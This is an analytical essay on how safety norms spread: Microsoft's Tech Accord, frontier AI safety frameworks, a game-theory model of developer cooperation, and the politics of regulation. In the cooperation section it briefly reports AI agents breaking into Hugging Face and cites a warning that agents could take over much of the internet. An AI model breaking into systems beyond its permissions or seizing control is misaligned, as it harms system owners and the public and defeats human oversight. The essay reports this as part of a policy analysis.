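Most of the norm entrepreneurs Finnemore and Sikkink describe are campaigners with no commercial interest, but Microsoft tried to play the same role as a company. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention". Under his proposal, governments would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, to report software flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling them, and to show restraint in developing cyberweapons. Technology companies would act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland". Governments were making little progress on their own, and the United Nations expert group on the subject failed to reach a consensus that year.

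In April 2018, 34 companies, including Facebook, Cisco, Oracle and Nokia, joined Microsoft's Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect all their customers, to refuse to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises", to help users and developers defend themselves, and to share information about threats. Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez point out in *Governing Cyberspace* (eds. Broeders and van den Berg, 2020) that the second promise does not stop a company from helping one state attack another.

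The accord had 110 members by July 2019: 63 American, 39 European, four Asian and four South American. No Chinese, Russian or Israeli companies had joined, and neither had Google. Between 4 and 17 companies joined in each of the seven rounds after the launch. Membership was growing steadily, but it had not accelerated as it would after a tipping point.

Many of the smaller members seem to have joined the accord to be associated with the larger ones. Avast, a Czech antivirus firm, announced that it had joined Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco and thirty other "tech giants". Joining also required little of members. The accord consists of four points in eight sentences, and nobody checks whether members keep to it. By contrast, the Global Network Initiative, a pact on privacy and censorship among companies and civil society groups, has independent assessors examine its member companies every two years.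 A careless company could have joined the accord as easily as a careful one, so membership gave customers very little information. Still, publicity cannot be the whole explanation. As Gorwa and Peez observe, only 40 of the 110 members issued a statement about joining, and Facebook and Cisco were not among them.

In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that Microsoft had joined PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency, in 2007 as its first partner. Gorwa and Peez interpret the company's later campaign using a model of how companies come to promote norms they once violated. In this model, a company first denies the problem, then makes concessions, then accepts the norm, and finally presses competitors to accept it too, so that they bear the same costs. Smith described the accord as partly an attempt to "create a floor" under the industry's conduct.

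Companies that promote norms generally change their own behaviour first and hope that other companies will copy them, whereas campaign groups try to change what states and businesses do. Unusually, Microsoft did both, according to Hurel and Lobato (2018) in *Unpacking Cyber Norms*, and set up a diplomacy team to do it. They also describe some unease among governments, which are happy to have technology companies as suppliers and technical experts but reluctant to let them write the rules.

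A principled reason for that reluctance is that companies, unlike governments, need not respect accountability, transparency or fairness, as Kilovaty (2019) argues in *Are Tech Companies Becoming the Primary Legislators in International Cyberspace?* Companies cannot pass laws, but the principles they promote may influence what states do and in time become customary international law, without any elected body having approved them. Kilovaty grants that companies were filling a gap governments had left and that their users really were vulnerable, but he objects to companies being the ones to fill it.

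Governments mostly declined the invitation. After an earlier Microsoft paper, some officials had asked why the company proposed norms for states but none for its own industry. In War on the Rocks' *Private Companies Take the Lead on Cyber Security* (2018), cybersecurity researcher Tim Maurer regards the accord as partly an answer to them. Others said there were already plenty of frameworks and they could not see what a new convention would add. Sceptics also noted that some of the vulnerabilities came from insecure software.

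France was more receptive. In November 2018 it launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which it had planned closely with Microsoft. (The AI declaration of 2026 with a similar name is separate.) But the main cyber powers did not join. That month the UN General Assembly voted for two competing processes of its own, one backed by the United States and the other by Russia. By then Smith was calling the Digital Geneva Convention a "long-term aspiration".

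A company can be a norm entrepreneur, at least in a norm's first stage. Microsoft got its proposal onto the agenda and recruited more than a hundred other companies. It had much less success with the states whose behaviour it most wanted to change, and had little to offer them in return.

### From one safety policy to twelve

Frontier safety frameworks began with one company's promises about its own conduct. The idea came from METR, a non-profit evaluator, which introduced it in 2023. A developer would say in advance which dangerous capabilities it was looking for, what safeguards each would require, and when it would stop if the safeguards were not ready. METR is closer to the classic norm entrepreneur than Microsoft is, since it sells no models, though a norm of testing creates work for testers.

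Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It based the policy's safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Finnemore and Sikkink call this technique framing. People resist a new rule less if it looks like an extension of one they already accept. Smith also used framing when he borrowed the name of the Geneva Conventions.

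OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Both used their own terms but kept the basic design.

Days after Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, governments and companies met at the AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Four more companies signed later.

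METR has tracked the results in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first version, from August 2024, compared three policies. The December 2025 version covers twelve, adding those of Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived. At least eight of the twenty companies that had made the promise were still missing from the list, which included no Chinese companies.

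### Which parts the companies copied

METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Element | Policies that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
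| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| A timetable for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

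Six companies have all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere has four.

Promises are more common when companies can keep them without ever giving up a sale. Every company promises some safeguards, some oversight and a plan for updates. Fewer promise to stop, and the fewest promise the kind of thorough testing that might give them a reason to stop. METR also records only whether a policy includes an element, so a firm commitment and a vague intention both count.

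Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all have thresholds for biological weapons, but they define them differently. In the version METR examined, Anthropic's policy set a threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such weapons. OpenAI's "High" level also concerns help to novices, but it is defined relative to what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

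If a competitor has already released something equally dangerous, Meta could argue that its own model enables nothing unique. OpenAI could make that argument less easily, because its baseline stays fixed at 2021 regardless of what competitors release.

The companies also disagree about which dangers belong in a framework. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and G42's has a similar scope. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon add the automation of AI research, which could speed up the development of more dangerous models. Google DeepMind also includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. NVIDIA and Cohere focus more on risks in particular applications, such as discrimination.

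### From company policy to law

In 2025, lawmakers and regulators adopted the basic design. The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. If the model had already reached every tier, further gains in capability would not require the company to do more under its own policy.

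The code therefore requires more than some of the voluntary frameworks contain. According to METR, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, so they would have to write some if they signed. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility while the science is young. The code's requirement that tiers be measurable leaves less flexibility.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, though the developer chooses the thresholds itself. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks.

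This route into law partly answers Kilovaty's objection. Elected legislators in two states decided that developers must have frameworks, and future legislators can change that requirement. But under SB 53, companies still write most of the rules they must follow.

### How far the norm has spread, and why

Among large developers outside China, publishing a framework has reached the cascade stage. Twelve companies have published one, which is well over a third of the twenty that signed the Seoul commitments, and California law now requires large developers to publish. The one-third threshold is not very reliable here, though, because Finnemore and Sikkink derived it from states, which are easy to count, and nobody has settled which companies are frontier developers. If the total included every company that trains large models, the share would be much smaller.

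The absence of Chinese companies is a more serious limit. If a leading Chinese developer released a model that helped people make biological weapons, restraint by twelve others would do little good. Such a developer is critical to the norm in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. They allow that a norm can be regional without being global, which fairly describes this one at the end of 2025.

The expectation that a developer will stop development when its safeguards are inadequate is much weaker. It is still emerging and may be losing ground. In December 2025, eight of the twelve policies had conditions for halting development, but Anthropic, which wrote the first policy, dropped its pledge to pause when it rewrote the document in 2026. Neither expectation is internalised, or taken for granted, since companies still dispute which models their policies cover and what the words require.

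Persuasion best explains the first policy, since METR had an idea and Anthropic agreed to try it. Imitation is the most likely explanation for the next two. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul commitments called for such frameworks, and they kept Anthropic's structure. They may also have had upcoming government rules in mind. Hurel and Lobato, citing earlier research, note that companies sometimes promote norms to avoid state regulation, and the EU had been negotiating its AI Act for years.

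For the other nine, pressure from the Seoul summit seems the strongest explanation. The summit set a deadline, and three of the largest companies published their frameworks within days of it. Naver is South Korean, and its government was a host of the summit. The companies most willing to sign may also have been those already planning to publish, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because fewer signatories would then have failed to publish. The pressure was still weak, since a company could sign publicly and then publish nothing, with no penalty beyond some criticism.

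The effect of expected regulation is hard to separate from that of summit pressure. The EU code and SB 53 both came after the February 2025 deadline, so neither can have compelled those companies to publish. But the companies could see that some rules were coming, and a company that wrote its own framework first had a chance to influence them. The effect of regulation from now on is clearer, because a developer covered by SB 53 can weaken its framework but can no longer go without one. If companies outside the reach of these laws let their frameworks lapse while the others keep theirs, that would suggest that the law was doing more than any shared belief to sustain the practice.

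The frameworks may have spread further than Microsoft's proposal because they were easier to accept, partly since they required so little. Microsoft asked governments to give up weapons they valued, while at Seoul governments asked companies to adopt a practice that three of the leading ones had already taken up, and let each company fill in the details.

### What the first mover gains, and how it can lose it

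Anthropic's policy was stronger evidence that the company cared about safety in September 2023 than a similar policy would be today. No rival had one and no law required one, so a developer indifferent to safety had little reason to write one. A company that published its policy in February 2025 may have wanted only to avoid embarrassment at the Paris AI summit. Now that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, doing so may show only that a company obeys the law.

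The first actor to adopt a practice also gets to choose its vocabulary. SB 53 refers to frameworks and capability thresholds, much as the company policies do. A developer that already works this way has less to change when such a law takes effect.

But the entrepreneur loses this advantage as others adopt its practice. Once twelve companies have safety frameworks, having one no longer distinguishes any of them. To stand out, the entrepreneur has to do more than the common version requires, or point to a longer record of doing what it said.

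Actors can gain some credibility before they have such a record. Gorwa and Peez describe Smith as having become a "cybersecurity statesman" who met world leaders and was listened to as a trusted voice. At that point, nobody had checked whether the accord's members were keeping their promises. People can easily withdraw trust they have given this early.

Critics can take away a norm entrepreneur's credibility by using the entrepreneur's own methods. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that campaigners for a norm often point out the gap between what someone says and what they do, and hold that person responsible for it. A company that has told everyone else how to behave is an obvious target. Maurer expected the signatories of the Tech Accord to face this kind of criticism, and thought it one of the accord's benefits. He argued in War on the Rocks that even if companies sometimes turn out to be hypocrites,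 a published norm gives outsiders a baseline for judging them.

The baseline is more demanding for some developers than for others. When Anthropic released a third-level model in 2025, critics could quote its 2023 promise about defining the fourth level. Nobody could accuse Cohere of breaking its conditions for halting development, because it had none. A precise early promise exposes a company to more criticism than a vague late one, even if the company that made it behaves better. Observers who only count broken promises will therefore favour the developers that promised least.

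SB 53 may strengthen this incentive to be vague. Once a developer must comply with its own framework, a prosecutor could cite any exact number in it, so the company's lawyers have reason to take the numbers out. Requirements on content, such as the EU code's measurable tiers, limit how vague the framework can be.

An early mover will have to change its policy eventually, because it wrote the first version when people knew least about the risks, and some of its thresholds will turn out to be badly drawn. All twelve companies say they will update their policies, so outsiders have to decide whether a given change corrects a mistake or evades a commitment. The timing is often the best clue. A company that changes a threshold long before any of its models comes close to it, and publishes its reasons alongside the old text, has little to gain in the short term from dropping the old rule. If it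 makes the same change in the week before a launch that the old rule would have blocked, outsiders have good reason to suspect that it changed the rule to allow the launch.

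## What do firms gain from writing and adopting common standards?

A developer that persuades its rivals to copy its safety practices can no longer stand out by following them. It may still benefit, because caution is less of a competitive disadvantage when its rivals are cautious too. Developers face what social scientists call a collective-action problem: every company might prefer that all of them test thoroughly, but each also has a reason to let the others do it alone.

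### Two developers and a shortcut

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model fully or cut corners and launch early. The numbers are each developer's profit after any later losses from accidents.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

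If B is careful, A gets 4 by cutting corners and only 3 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by doing the same and nothing by being careful. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 1, when both could have had 3 by being careful. A mutual promise to be careful does not solve the problem, since each would still gain by breaking it.

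A penalty can make caution the better choice for a company. Cutting corners is worth exactly 1 more than caution whatever the other company does, so the expected penalty has to be above 1. A fine of 5 is enough if regulators catch more than one breach in five.

Companies may also restrain each other without a regulator, because they release models again and again. Suppose each is careful until the other cuts corners, and then cuts corners in every later round. A breach now brings an extra 1 today but costs 2 in each round that follows, when both companies get 1 instead of 3. If a company values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one, it will stay careful as long as

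1 ≤ 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + … = 2*d* / (1 − *d*),

which holds when *d* is at least one-third.

This assumes that B notices the breach at once. If B needs two rounds to find out, A collects the extra 1 twice before B responds, and *d* must be at least 0.58. Outside evaluators can therefore make cooperation easier, even without the power to fine anyone, by shortening the time a breach stays hidden.

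Repetition also stops helping if a company believes that the next model will decide the race, since there are then no later rounds to lose. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats such a finish line as speculative and suggests that AI companies may instead race indefinitely to stay ahead of each other.

### What makes cooperation easier

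Askell and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, name five factors that help companies cooperate, including trust that the others will be careful too. Trust makes no difference in a single round of the game above, because A should cut corners even if it is certain that B will not. Trust begins to matter when companies gain less from cutting corners.

Suppose that launching early against a careful rival brings 2.5 instead of 4. Now A prefers to be careful if B is careful and to cut corners if B does. A should be careful if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that B will be. Changing any one of the other four factors as shown in the table lowers the required chance to one-half.

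| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Low advantage | A company gains little by cutting corners while others are careful | The lone corner-cutter gets 2, not 2.5 |
| Low exposure | A company loses little by being careful while others are not | The lone careful company gets 0.5, not 0 |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all are careful | Both get 3.5, not 3 |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if all cut corners | Both get 0.5, not 1 |

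In late 2026, the shared downside was the easiest of these to see. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is one executive's guess, but a serious accident at any company could bring lawsuits and new restrictions for all of them. Much of the loss would still fall on people who never bought an AI product, and Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing such harm.

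The shared benefit is plausible but hard to measure. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, which would benefit every developer.

Developers still risk a lot by pausing alone and can gain a lot by continuing while others pause. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Developers also have rivals who may not agree to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September that the best closed American models were just over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors, whose weights anyone can download. A company that waited 90 days by itself could lose most of that lead. The advantage of not waiting probably grows as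 models do more of the work of building their successors.

Trust between developers is also low. OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised. But the blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are getting less access than that, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

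Some developers say they would cooperate under certain conditions. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that meant this would want better verification. But as long as verification is impossible, a company could say it insincerely without having to act on it.

### What a company gains for itself

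A standard would need less enforcement if following it were profitable. Askell and colleagues summarise the usual economic account, in which buyers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy something else. A shared standard could give buyers of AI models some of the safety information they lack, and cautious customers such as banks and hospitals might pay for that information.

There is little evidence that customers reward developers for responsible practices. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they sometimes do, but gives no figures. Some cautious customers can instead run an open-weight model on their own computers, which gives them control over it at a lower price. These customers may care more about where their data goes than about whether the developer tested if the model could help someone make biological weapons.

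Government purchasing looks more promising. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that a federal testing framework would help get advanced models to government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and American allies. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, so this is a seller's account of how to reach large customers. He also quotes Sam Altman's proposal for an international forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". If governments adopted this proposal, firms would have to follow the standard to enter part of the market. That would be a much stronger reason to comply than a modest premium from careful buyers.

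Cheaper insurance is still mostly a theoretical benefit. An insurer might charge less to a developer that meets a standard, much as it might for a building with sprinklers. But to set the discount, it would need to know how much the standard reduces losses, and nobody has a long record of losses from frontier models. A standard that many companies follow could eventually produce that record.

Investors might value a standard because it lowers the risk of a ruinous accident. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of its training delay, but this is weak evidence, partly because they were recovering from a fall the previous week, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

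The most specific evidence concerns recruitment. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. He calls the wider process a "Race to the Top", in which competition spreads good practices instead of eroding them.

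This is a believable account of how a practice spreads, since developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. But it comes from the company itself and includes no figures on how many candidates would have joined anyway. thezvi points out that someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise X, and that other companies may then overestimate how much recruits care about it. A company could check this by asking candidates about X after they have accepted jobs elsewhere and no longer have anyone to please.

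If rivals copy a practice that helps Anthropic recruit, Anthropic loses that advantage. Recruitment is therefore a good reason to adopt a practice early, but a weaker reason to want every firm to adopt it.

### The reward of simpler regulation

Companies may also accept a common standard to avoid many different ones. Lehane wants states to pass laws that mirror one another until Congress acts, and warns that a patchwork of different laws would take money away from safety, especially at small companies. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, similarly argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

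Writing one incident report instead of several saves work. But large companies would also save, and a single law can be weaker than the ones it replaces, so much of the argument is about preemption, a rule that stops states from passing their own laws on a subject Congress has covered. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's June proposal specified preemption far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors on which the rest depends. If Congress had enacted it in that form, companies would have received the benefit of preemption before anyone had worked out their obligations.

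Congress may not offer that exchange much longer. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand. CCIA had estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but it based the figure on its own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

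### What a company gains by writing the rules

Developers that help write a standard gain more than those that only adopt it. The least objectionable of these extra benefits is a reputation for expertise. Officials who need to know whether a test is feasible will call the people who have run it. Those people then hear about the government's plans early and have a chance to influence them.

A firm that writes a standard can also keep the requirements close to what it already does. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's policy framework from June, would have developers publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. Anthropic already publishes such reports and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

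In its November statement, OpenAI recommends that shared capability thresholds rely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. It also says it has decided to publish its own perplexity results over time, despite their commercial sensitivity. Publishing the results helps outsiders, but perplexity scores depend on which text the tester uses, and a company that proposes the measure has an early chance to influence that choice. OpenAI says standards must accommodate different technical approaches.

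Requirements based on a careful company's own practice may be the best available, and lawmakers would be foolish to ignore them just because the company benefits. But the requirements may leave out whatever the company does badly, because nobody involved in writing them has an interest in raising it.

Finally, a standard can burden competitors more than the company that wrote it. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose compliance costs each developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $500 million. If the smaller company leaves the market and the larger one gains $200 million of its sales at a 40% profit margin, the larger one earns $80 million from a rule that costs it $50 million. It would support the rule even if the rule did nothing for safety.

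### Who sits on the committees

Formal standards bodies give more people a say than private talks between a company and a legislator, but taking part is expensive. The members of ISO, for example, are national standards bodies, which nominate experts to its technical committees. ISO does not pay these experts, and a standard can take years to finish. Large companies and consultancies can spare an employee for that long more easily than a consumer group or a start-up. European law requires standards bodies to encourage participation by consumers, workers and small firms, but many of these groups still have nobody they can send.

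The committees work by consensus, which in practice means that no important group keeps up its opposition. A strict limit that several large companies would fail is likely to meet opposition, while a requirement to have a documented process is not. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, consists mostly of such process requirements. An organisation that follows it must assess and treat its risks, but the standard does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous to release.

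Industry influence is only one reason AI safety standards might focus on processes. ISO's standards for managing quality and information security do too, because organisations of every size and type have to be able to use them. Company engineers know which tests work, and without them a committee might write requirements that nobody could carry out. Still, a customer who sees a certificate for one of these standards learns that the company has a procedure for managing risk, but much less about what the company would do if the procedure blocked a profitable launch.

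### Why companies ask for laws

If a developer wants to be careful but fears that its rivals won't be, a law is the most direct way to get them to do the same. Microsoft made this argument about facial recognition in 2018, when, according to Askell and colleagues, it called for regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing the technology's risks. Without regulation or liability, a company that wants to build safeguards against misuse may find that they cost more than they bring in.

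Competition law gives firms another reason to want common standards set by statute, since they can obey a statute without making agreements with each other. If competitors agree to delay their products, a court may see them as having agreed to restrict supply. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. Amodei likewise wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

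Anthropic called for stricter rules as 2026 went on. It had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but in June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. His September essay proposed a three-step plan: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, common standards and limits on the pace of AI development among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

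In October, Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill. It would let the government block a model's release if it found an imminent risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the results and let independent evaluators review the models routinely. The word "imminent" could matter more than either threshold, because a regulator might be sure that a model was dangerous without being able to show that the harm was close.

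*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on 30 November, outlines legislation with five elements. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

- Frontier companies would assess risks whenever they start training a new model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
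- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that developers could not pass without matching improvements in safety.

This goes further than the October bill as the press described it, because regulators could intervene during training, not just shortly before a release. Amodei does not propose values for the thresholds.

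OpenAI's requests also grew. In its June blueprint, OpenAI wrote that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation. In July, Lehane warned states against "mission creep" and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. By August, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company wanted California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September it asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

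OpenAI's statement of 30 November proposes two principles. The first is to limit how much smarter than people an AI system becomes, with limits that can change over time. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question should be whether humans can still monitor the model. OpenAI says shared standards are essential so that caution does not put a company "at a competitive disadvantage", which is almost exactly the two-developer problem. But the statement contains no draft law or penalty, so it leaves open what would happen to a company that cut corners.

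### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they govern instead of the public. According to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, he argues that a large developer can spread the fixed costs of audits and assessments over a single family of models, while a business that makes many small custom models cannot.

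Amodei would exempt smaller companies, and the FRONTIER Act similarly covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These exemptions answer much of Sacks's objection but not all of it. A growing challenger would face the whole cost when it crossed the threshold, and a threshold set in computing operations will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper.

Ya Libnan replies instead that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that people can download and alter. The two replies are hard to reconcile. If the law exempts small models, it avoids most of the burden Sacks describes but does not address those dangers. If it covers them, his complaint about fixed costs becomes much stronger.

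Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, makes a more moderate criticism. He told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he worries that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending enormous sums, have little to protect them from cheaper competitors and need to persuade investors that their lead will last. Rules that restrict open-weight models would help them do so. He does not want the companies to decide what safety means or who may compete, and fears that they could form a "safety cartel". This objection applies with more force to an industry-run standards body. He prefers public rules such as the EU's AI Act, together with competition law that keeps customers from being locked in to one supplier.

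Here, too, the danger can be real despite the commercial motive. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told the same publication that people can remove an open-weight model's refusals of harmful requests, and that misuse is hard to prevent once a version without those refusals is public. Von Thun could accept this and still object to letting developers of closed models write the remedy.

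In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. A slowdown that binds everyone could help the leader stay ahead. Amodei partly answers the worry about self-policing in Part 2, where he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi). His answer leaves open how much influence a company should have over the law that replaces self-regulation.

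Other critics think the proposals are too lenient on the companies. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei opposes a halt because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. A ban would cost Anthropic far more than a slowdown that its rivals had to share, so his position is consistent with commercial motives as well as his stated reasons.

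### Telling sincerity from advantage

A company's requests are evidence of its motives only if a company interested solely in profit would have asked for something else. Two provisions in Part 2 are therefore useful evidence. thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a developer from being sued. A company trying to avoid regulation would want the opposite of both.

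These provisions are weaker evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals, because lawsuits and stricter state laws would affect those rivals too, and a rich company can better afford the lawyers. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic supported a rule that hurt it more than its competitors, rather than one it already meets. Its proposed waiting period might be such a rule if Anthropic relies more than its rivals on its own models to build new ones, but outsiders would need comparable figures from several companies to know.

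The timing could reflect either commercial interest or sincere concern. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds it "very suspicious" that American companies want a slower pace just as cheaper Chinese models undercut them. But the Hugging Face break-in and faster progress in using AI to build AI came in the same months, so a sincere developer might also have spoken up then. Amodei's earlier record is some evidence of sincerity, since he argued for regulation before the Senate in July 2023 and supported state transparency laws in 2025. His support for tighter chip export controls doesn't show which motive he has, because the controls would slow Chinese competitors whether he fears authoritarian power or wants profit.

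Voluntary action, such as Anthropic's training delay, is better evidence than a speech, particularly if the company continues it when rivals do not follow. But according to Diario TI, Amodei presents his company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. If Anthropic drops them once Congress loses interest, they will look more like lobbying.

A company can easily have both commercial and safety motives. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, but they do not find this assumption plausible, because the people who run and work for companies also care about what their products do. Loke thinks the developers have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". Either motive could lead a company to want its rivals bound by the same rule.

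Because an author's motives alone are not enough to judge a proposal, legislators can ask which of its clauses they would keep if the author gained nothing from them. They would probably keep independent testing, but a ban on stronger state laws would need a separate justification.

The revised FRONTIER Act offers a test of OpenAI's motives. In July, when Obernolte and Trahan's plan would have limited what states could do, Lehane called their work on a federal framework "a productive step forward". If OpenAI lobbies just as hard for a version that lets stronger state laws stand, that would be good evidence that it wants the safety requirements for their own sake. If its support fades, preemption was probably a large part of what it wanted.

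## Why do governments take up the same standards for different reasons?

The ministers and legislators who receive these proposals have their own interests. They can make companies follow a safety standard, which no company can do to its rivals, but nobody can make ministers and legislators follow one.

### Companies and governments compared

| | Frontier developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Customers, recruits, simpler regulation, rivals under the same rules | Security, influence abroad, investment, public trust, information about models |
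| Who can punish a breach | Regulators, courts, customers, investors, staff | Voters, national courts and, to a limited extent, other governments |
| What compliance costs | Staff, testing, delayed sales | Enforcement budgets, lost investment, perhaps a lead over a rival |
| How long a promise lasts | Until managers rewrite it, or longer if the law requires it | Often until the next change of government |
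| Who can verify it | Evaluators, auditors and regulators with access | Foreign intelligence services, journalists and any inspectors it admits |
| How easily it can leave | Easily if the standard is voluntary, otherwise by giving up the market | By announcement, or after a treaty's notice period |

A company that dislikes a law can lobby against it, challenge it in court or give up the market. Governments can get out of an international commitment more easily. They can withdraw, or stop complying and wait to see whether anyone objects. National courts can hold ministers to a statute, but only until the legislature changes it. Other governments can retaliate with tariffs or sanctions, which a small country may fear much more than a large one.

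Elections can also end a government's commitments early. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the federal government, and Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Companies abandon commitments too, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but their managers don't face election opponents who campaign on reversing what they promised.

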